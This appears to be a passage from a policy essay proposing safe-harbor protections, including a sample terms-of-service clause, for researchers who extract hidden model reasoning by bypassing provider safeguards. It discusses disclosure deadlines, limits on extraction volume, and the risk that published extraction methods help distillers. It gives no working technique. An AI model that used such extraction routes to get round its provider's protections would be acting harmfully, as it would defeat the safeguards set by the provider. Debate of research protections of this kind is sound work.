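Congress has shown more interest in punishing extraction than in protecting people who study it. The House bill against model theft has no exception for research done without the provider's permission, though Maldonado has proposed adding one.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a broader bill on September 24. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A board and fines alone would not stop a provider from suing or suspending a researcher, but a board with the power to set rules for providers could require them to offer a safe harbor, as Klyman and colleagues want governments to do. Warner is a plausible sponsor for such a rule because in 2024 he supported the request for a copyright exemption for AI research.

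### The forms compared

Seven forms of protection are available or have serious support. They differ most in whether they keep a researcher's account open:

| Form | Whom it binds | Does it stop suspension? | Does it cover strangers' data? | Who can withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company promise | The provider that makes it | Only if it includes the technical half | No, strangers can still sue | The provider, for future research |
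| Independent appeal against suspension | A provider that agrees to accept the decisions | It reverses wrongful suspensions | No | The provider, unless a law requires the appeal |
| Prosecutors' policy | Federal prosecutors | No | Only against charges under the CFAA | The Justice Department, at any time |
| Copyright exemption | Anyone suing under section 1201 | No | Only for locks on computer programs | It lapses unless the Librarian of Congress renews it every three years |
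| Statutory defense, as in Belgium | Courts and prosecutors in that country | No | Only what is needed to show the flaw, and privacy law still applies | The legislature |
| Vetted right of access, as in the EU's platform law | The provider, once a regulator approves the request | It secures the approved data, not the account | Yes, under strict security rules | The legislature |
| Delayed release of older models' reasoning | The provider that releases it | Researchers would have no safeguard to bypass | No, users would have to agree | The provider, but it cannot recall what it has published |

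Only the first two protections deal directly with account suspension, the penalty researchers have most reason to fear, and both need the provider's agreement unless a law imposes them. The legal protections are harder to cancel but don't stop the provider from suspending the account. A researcher therefore needs at least one from each group. The copyright exemption is the least useful of the seven because a model's reasoning probably isn't copyrighted.

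Delayed release of hidden reasoning would avoid most of the legal questions. If a provider stopped hiding a model's reasoning once it had two newer models on sale, researchers could experiment on the older model and read its reasoning without bypassing safeguards or asking permission. They still couldn't study the newest models this way, so delayed release would reduce the need for a safe harbor but not eliminate it.

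### A sample clause

A provider could put the following clause in its terms today. A legislature could also require one like it.

1. The provider authorizes research into how its models reach their answers, whether it describes their reasoning accurately, and whether hidden reasoning leaks private data. It waives its bans on bypassing safeguards for this research. It will not sue people, report them to the police or suspend their accounts if they meet the conditions below.
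2. Anyone may ask a model for its reasoning. People who plan to extract the text in any other way first register their names, their accounts and their research question. They do not need approval.
3. A person or team may extract up to 500 passages of reasoning a year, however many accounts they use. The passages must come from their own sessions or from those of people who have agreed.
4. Nobody may train a model on the text or pass it to someone who will. The only exception is a classifier that stays within the study.
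5. Researchers who find personal data about people who have not agreed stop, tell the provider, and delete the data within seven days.
6. Researchers report an extraction method within seven days of confirming it. They keep the method confidential until the provider fixes the flaw or declines to, or until 90 days have passed. They may publish their other findings at any time. If a fix cuts a registered study short, the provider supplies the reasoning from the study's own sessions, up to the limit.
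7. The provider may suspend an account that appears to break these conditions. An independent panel reviews the suspension within ten working days and can order the provider to restore the account. Changes to this clause apply only to later research.

The limit of 500 passages is a compromise. It lets researchers estimate, to within about 4.4 percentage points, how often summaries mislead readers, and it is a twentieth of the 10,000 prompts in the mathematics experiment on distillation. A set that small could still help a rival, so the limit reduces the damage a dishonest researcher could do but doesn't eliminate it.

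The exception for classifiers is meant to let university labs build deception detectors. A classifier only sorts text into categories, so it cannot pass the reasoning on to users as a chatbot could. The lab must keep the classifier private because a rival could use it to grade the outputs of a model in training.

OpenAI took until October 23 to fix a flaw that Xint had found in August, so the Code's 30 business days look short for this kind of problem. Ninety days would have been enough. But a researcher who reports a method usually loses the use of it and then can't finish studying the reasoning. The last sentence of the sixth condition therefore requires providers to hand over a small amount of raw text that they know is genuine. Providers will probably like this requirement least, but in exchange they hear about a flaw within a week, before a distiller has had months to use it.

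### The clause and the four cases

In the asking case, the subscriber is fully protected without filling in a form, which matters because someone who types an idle question will never have read the clause. The limit of 500 still applies because a person can use a script to ask the same question thousands of times.

Green's version of the own-block case easily qualifies because he extracted no reasoning text. Under the sixth condition, he could have published his results about Claude as soon as Anthropic told him it saw no security implications. OpenAI had said only that it could not reproduce his findings, so he would have had to wait until it responded to his scripts or the 90 days passed. A researcher who extracts the model's reasoning from their own blocks to check the summaries also qualifies, although the government's definition of good-faith security research would exclude them.

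The clause does not cover what the August team did with public logs. The team decoded 315,320 blocks, more than 600 times the limit, without the consent of the people who had posted them. It could have shown the leak with donated logs and asked the providers to scan the rest. That approach would not have produced an independent count of how many people were exposed, and providers have little reason to publish one themselves. A provider could make an exception for a project that an ethics board had approved, but it could waive only its own claims, so the people who posted the blocks could still sue.

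GitHub's bug bounty program partly addresses that problem. GitHub may pass information from a researcher's report to an affected third party, but only after that party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher. This works when the third party is another company, but nobody could collect such promises from the owners of thousands of anonymous logs.

The competitor fails the conditions on training and volume even if it registers. It also gains nothing by registering honestly, because doing so would identify it to the provider.

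### Distillers who pose as researchers

Dishonest competitors would pose as researchers. Distillers already set up fraudulent accounts through programs for researchers, and twenty fake teams could collect 10,000 passages a year with each team staying within the limit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that a safe harbor does not enable more abuse, because protection depends on what people did, which a court or reviewer judges afterwards. That seems right for lawsuits. A distiller who is caught has broken the safe harbor's conditions and can still be sued, and one who is never caught would not have been sued anyway. The argument is weaker for suspensions, because a distiller whose account stays open during a dispute can keep distilling the model. The sample clause therefore lets the provider suspend the account first and gives the panel ten working days to decide. An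 honest researcher may lose two weeks to a false alarm, which is unpleasant but much better than losing the account.

The provider could also check registrants' identities, as OpenAI did with Green. That would make it harder to run twenty fake teams, but it would also deter researchers with good reason not to give a company their passport. The check should therefore apply only to people who extract text.

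The clause would add little to what distillers can do already. According to Anthropic, they have run thousands of accounts without any safe harbor. A route that requires a registered name and allows 500 passages a year would be a slow way for them to collect training data.

### Limits that nobody can check

Only about half of these conditions meet the fourth premise's requirement that someone be able to check them. A provider can count the blocks an account sends back and see when a report arrived, but it cannot tell whether a researcher deleted a stranger's address or whether a file of recovered text ended up in somebody's training data.

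The volume limit has to compensate for the weaknesses of the other safeguards. If a registered researcher secretly breaks the ban on training, a rival gets at most 500 passages from that project. The provider could also require researchers to keep a log of their work, as the Belgian authorities recommend, and let the panel inspect it in a dispute. A log would not reveal a secret copy, but it would be difficult to forge a log that matched the provider's own records.

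No panel that can do this exists yet. Longpre's group suggested that partner organizations of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American program that shares computing power with researchers, could help review appeals. Reviewers would need to see confidential records from several competing companies, which would make them as attractive to thieves as METR is. Panel members paid by a single provider would also find it hard to rule against that provider. If providers cannot agree on a panel, the clause becomes a promise that each company interprets for itself, which is roughly what researchers had in 2024.

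### Methods that help attackers

Publishing a way to extract reasoning helps distillers until the provider fixes the flaw. This is a real drawback of the sample clause, under which Green could still have published the part about Claude in May because Anthropic had declined to act. If the clause did not allow this, a company could silence a researcher indefinitely by calling a flaw unimportant and leaving it open. A company worried about copying can prevent early publication under the clause simply by accepting the report.

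Publishing a method after a fix carries a smaller risk. Xint found a method that OpenAI's earlier fixes had missed, and a distiller could study published work in the same way to look for gaps. But Xint reported the method, and OpenAI closed the gap. If researchers had to keep every method secret forever, other honest researchers could not check whether the fixes worked, while distillers would keep looking for gaps.
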